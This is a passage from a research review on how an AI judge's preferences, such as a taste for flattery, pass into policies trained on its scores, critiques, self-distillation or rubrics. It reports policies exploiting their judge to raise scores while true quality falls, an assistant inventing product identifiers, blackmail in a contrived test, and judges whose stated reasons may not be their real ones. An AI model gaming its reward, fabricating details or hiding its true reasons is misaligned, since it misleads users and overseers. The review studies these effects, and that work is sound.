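Both kinds of judge gave one score per answer, so the amount of information in the scores doesn't explain why their effects were so different. Accuracy doesn't explain it either. On a fixed test set, an immediate judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely than a reasoning judge with 4 billion did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Judges trained to reason without imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning had agreement scores of 85.1 and 86.0, but the policies trained with them again did well only with their own judges.

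*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. Judges compared pairs of short stories, and the policies learned from their choices through DPO, writing new pairs during training. The judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed test set, but the judges that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, according to a larger model used as the standard.

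That larger model also answered immediately. In both studies, the more successful judges usually worked the same way as the evaluator, so some of their advantage may come from having similar preferences. Raychev and colleagues also raise this possibility. When they had a different model compare the best policies from two of the settings, it chose the ones trained by immediate judges in only 42 of 80 cases. The two kinds of judge had also been trained differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

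A policy trained on simple verdicts can develop a very specific habit. In one run with an immediate judge, 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line when its rating peaked. The judge did not necessarily rate that line above others, since training may have settled on it by chance.

### Three ways to train on a critique

Training methods differ in whose words the policy learns to write.

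| Use of the critique | Text the policy trains on | What can pass from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The policy revises its answer and imitates the revision | Its own revision | Whatever the critique changed |
| The policy reassesses its answer after reading the critique | Its own first answer | Shifts in the policy's token probabilities |
| The policy learns to predict the critique | The judge's critique | Phrasing, reasons and corrections |

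The first method goes back at least to *Constitutional AI* in 2022. The critic's phrasing and reasons appear in the training text only if the policy repeats them in its revision.

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined revision with a reward. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B answered a prompt, received a critique from the much larger Qwen3-235B and wrote a second answer. The goal was to improve the policy's first answers, because users don't normally supply critiques.

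Simply rewarding both answers often failed to do this. On a logic puzzle called Knights and Knaves, it left first-answer accuracy at 35%, compared with 37% for ordinary GRPO. The policy had learned to use critiques without learning to do without them. (On one other puzzle, it raised accuracy from 13% to 95%.) Song and colleagues therefore trained the policy to write the revision y₁ in response to the original prompt x, with no critique in view:

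Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y₁ | x), where A = reward of y₁ − average reward of the first answers

In a second method, the policy learned to predict the judge's critique token by token alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for first answers.

| Task | GRPO | Imitating revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path puzzles | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
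| MATH-500 | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench stories (out of 10) | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Replacing each critique with one sentence on whether the answer was correct made imitating revisions less effective, so the content of the critiques accounted for some of the improvement.

### How a judge's taste gets into the revisions

Under the formula for imitating revisions, a judge's taste could also spread to the policy even if it doesn't affect the reward. Suppose 10% of the policy's first café answers contain praise, but 90% of the revisions do after the judge complains about a cold tone. Suppose also that half the first answers and all the revisions are correct, and that the reward depends only on correctness. Every revision then has an advantage of +0.5, so training pushes the policy toward the revisions, 90% of which contain praise.

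Subtracting the average reward of the revisions instead would prevent this, because every advantage would be zero. Song and colleagues rejected that option because, when the critiques work well, it also stops the policy from learning. With their formula, the push toward praise stops only once the policy's first answers are always correct.

Another possible correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the revision's probability without the critique to its probability with it:

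w = π(y₁ | x) / π(y₁ | x, y₀, c)

Here y₀ is the first answer. In the café example, revisions with praise get a weight of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and plain ones get a weight of 9. After weighting, 10% of the revisions contain praise, the same share as in the first answers. In general, the average update becomes the same as in reinforcement learning on the reward alone, so the critique affects only which answers the policy tries. But these weights vary greatly for long answers and made training unstable, and the researchers got better results without them. The version that worked best therefore leaves the judge's taste in the updates. The researchers didn't measure whether the model picked up any of that taste.

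Training a policy to predict critiques exposes it to the judge's own words, including any complaints about tone. The policy learns to write them as a critic would, in response to a separate prompt. This training also improved its answers to puzzles, so what it learns as a critic evidently affects how it answers. A learned preference for praise might also affect its answers, but the experiment didn't test for one.

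### The policy as its own teacher

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method that needs no revision. The policy writes an answer and receives feedback f. A copy of the policy then reads the feedback and assigns a new probability to each token of the original answer. Each token's advantage is

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, f, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

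This is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the policy itself after it has read the feedback. In one example, a user asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The policy's code included n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher gave lower probability to the tokens that had made the range too long and left the probabilities of most other tokens unchanged.

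The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. Before training, the model solved 27.9% of the problems. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and self-distillation to 48.8%, and self-distillation matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the model wrote after seeing feedback reached 42.7%. Self-distillation depends on the model's ability to use feedback, and it did worse than GRPO on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B.

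The token-level advantages, like the long gradient discussed earlier, cannot contain more information about the judge than the feedback does. If the only possible feedback is "correct" or "incorrect", the advantages for 500 tokens still carry at most 1 bit about the judge.

Some of the gain therefore comes from better use of information the policy already had. In another experiment, Hübotter and colleagues used tasks that gave only a score, and showed the teacher one of the policy's own successful attempts at the same question. Average accuracy was still 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

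Longer feedback from an outside judge can carry much more information. *MulFeRL* (2026) ran the same method with GPT-4o writing up to 1,024 tokens of feedback on each answer, or very roughly 1,000 bits. GPT-4o's words never become training text, but they can still shift the probability of each word of the policy's own answer. For example, a remark that the tone is cold could make each word of a compliment more likely.

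In Kara and Ersoy's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026), feedback in the form of step-by-step critiques beat reference solutions by 5.27 percentage points on reasoning tasks and GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards by 16.11. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, the critic copied the policy's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones in the policy's style. That format leaves the critic little room for its own phrasing or taste, so most of what it can pass on is corrections.

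### Habits that come along with the feedback

Self-distillation can also transmit things that nobody meant to teach. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) describes policies trained by a copy of themselves that was given the solution to each mathematics problem. Later, when given only the question, the policies still wrote phrases such as "the given solution", which made sense only for the teacher.

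*On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) reports a similar change in manner. A teacher that has seen the solution favors short, confident answers, and the student's answers become shorter and more confident too. The paper proposes training the student toward a teacher that has seen a correct solution and away from one that has seen an incorrect solution. Both teachers are brief and confident, so their effects on the student's manner largely cancel, while the difference in correctness remains.

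These habits came from seeing a solution, and a critic's preferences might behave differently. But Askin and colleagues found that token probabilities alone can pass on misalignment, and a teacher that has read a biased critique supplies the same kind of signal. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that misalignment can also develop over repeated rounds of self-distillation with harmless material.

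### Rubrics fix the reasons in advance

A rubric is a list of criteria that the judge applies one at a time, usually with a yes or no for each. The judge can give several verdicts per answer, and someone chooses the reasons for them before training starts. The policy doesn't see the rubric, so the verdicts still limit what it can learn, but the judge has less freedom in reaching them.

In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters when the rubrics stay the same. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen policy three times, with a different judge each time.

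| Judge during training | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The three policies scored about the same. Similarly, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) found that with written criteria, changing the judge's size or family shifted the resulting preference model's performance by at most a few hundredths.

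These are measures of quality, though, and two equally good policies can have different habits. Zhang and colleagues mention that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewarded longer answers, and the policy it trained hit the length limit more often. The judge's preference seems to have reached the policy despite the fixed rubric. The comparison also can't reveal a bias that all three judges share.

A rubric's wording determines how much room it leaves for the judge's taste. A judge can check whether "the answer states that the rent is monthly" by reading the answer, but has to decide for itself whether "the answer has a suitable tone." Zhang and colleagues compared four judges with a fifth on about 5,400 criteria. Chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.72 on criteria of the first kind and 0.61 on the second, although only 59 criteria were of the second kind. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges, cites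 Pombal and colleagues (2026), who found that judges using rubrics favor their own answers more on subjective criteria, such as tone, than on verifiable ones.

Whoever writes the rubric also has values. In *QUBRIC*, a model wrote the criteria by comparing a stronger model's answer with the policy's and listing what the policy's answer lacked. If the stronger model tends to open with praise, opening with praise could become a criterion, and every judge that applied the rubric would reward it.

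Omissions from a rubric also affect the trained model. When a shopping assistant was trained on criteria written for each query, its average helpfulness rose from 55 to 70, but its rate of invented product identifiers rose from 11% to 29% because the criteria did not penalize them. Adding five general criteria aimed at such side effects reduced the rate to 8%.

Detailed criteria don't prevent a policy from exploiting its judge, either. Liu, Yu and colleagues gave rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b to a judge that scored immediately. The judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b rose from 87.8 to 89.7, but policies still learned to raise their scores from the judge in ways that lowered their scores from gpt-oss-120b.

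### What a stated reason adds

A critique can identify a preference in far fewer examples than verdicts can. Suppose a judge that likes praise complains about a cold tone in one critique out of ten, while a judge without that taste does so in one out of 1,000. Each critique then supplies on average

0.1 · log₂(0.1 / 0.001) + 0.9 · log₂(0.9 / 0.999) ≈ 0.53 bits

of evidence for the preference. About 38 critiques would supply the 20 bits needed to single it out from a million alternatives, compared with roughly 2,800 tied comparisons from the café judge. The rates are invented, and the calculation is as idealized as the earlier one.

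Stated reasons also overcome two limits of verdicts. If flattering answers are always longer, verdicts alone cannot show whether the judge prefers flattery or length, but one remark that an answer is cold can. Verdicts also apply only to answers the policy has written, while a judge giving a critique can ask for a compliment the policy has never produced.

A stated reason may also affect situations other than the one it was written for. For example, "The user deserves some credit" applies to a cover letter as well as a café plan. The experiments on critiques described above did not test whether training on such remarks generalizes a value more widely than training on verdicts, because they measured task performance rather than values.

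### Values under imitation and preference training

The closest evidence comes from studies that track a model's values across stages of training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. The WildChat dataset consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, whose answers were mostly neutral. After training on it, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave neutral answers about immigration 38 percentage points more often, and nearly all of that change came in the first tenth of training. The Alpaca dataset contains mostly supportive answers, and training on it made the same model 15 points more supportive. Both datasets were made mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

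The researchers then trained the models on standard preference data with PPO, DPO and SimPO (a variant of DPO that needs no copy of the starting model). They call the changes minimal, which seems an understatement, because support on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO. Still, the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs expressed similar stances, so the labels carried little information about values.

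To test preference data that did depend on values, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one condition they marked every supporting answer as preferred, and in the other every opposing answer. Someone who knows this design needs only one bit to tell the two conditions apart, yet DPO on the first set of labels made the Llama model 53 points more supportive on immigration. SimPO shifted it by 15 points, and PPO barely shifted it.

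Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. DPO also had the advantage of training directly on answers that took the desired stance, whereas PPO could train on such answers only when the policy generated them.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in much larger models in 2026. They applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two versions of each model behaved much alike on tests of alignment dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating at programming tasks. The team warns against assuming the same of other model families. The result also doesn't show what reinforcement learning with a biased judge could do, since Gemini's rewards may have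 depended little on these traits.

Both studies suggest that imitation often sets a model's values and that later training on verdicts often leaves them in place. But neither compares the channels fairly, because the demonstrations and the verdicts came from different sources and concerned different things. No one appears to have published an experiment in which the same biased judge trains one copy of a policy with scores, another with critiques and a third with demonstrations. Such an experiment would use the same prompts for each copy, add an unbiased judge as a control, and measure how often each policy flatters its users. Critiques can carry more information than scores, which is a reason to expect them to transfer more of the judge's values, but no one has measured how much more.

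### Whether an auditor can read the judge's values

A developer worried about a judge's values can check critiques more easily than scores, because people can read critiques. If the café judge keeps complaining about cold answers, an auditor can find those complaints with a text search. With scores alone, the auditor would need thousands of near-ties to notice a 55% preference, or would need to test the judge on specially written pairs. Rubrics are even easier to check, because the auditor can read the criteria before training begins.

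This works only if the judge mentions its real reasons. A judge might write about the rent error while its score also reflects the missing compliment. Raychev and colleagues, for instance, rewarded their reasoning judges only for the final choice, so the training didn't require the written reasoning to be the true basis for that choice.

Finding and removing the revealing passages may not stop the transfer either. A Google DeepMind team reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from supervised fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. The traits they studied in Gemini included expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived scenario, all of which are visible in text. If the same is true of critiques, a developer could delete every complaint about tone and still train a policy that flatters.
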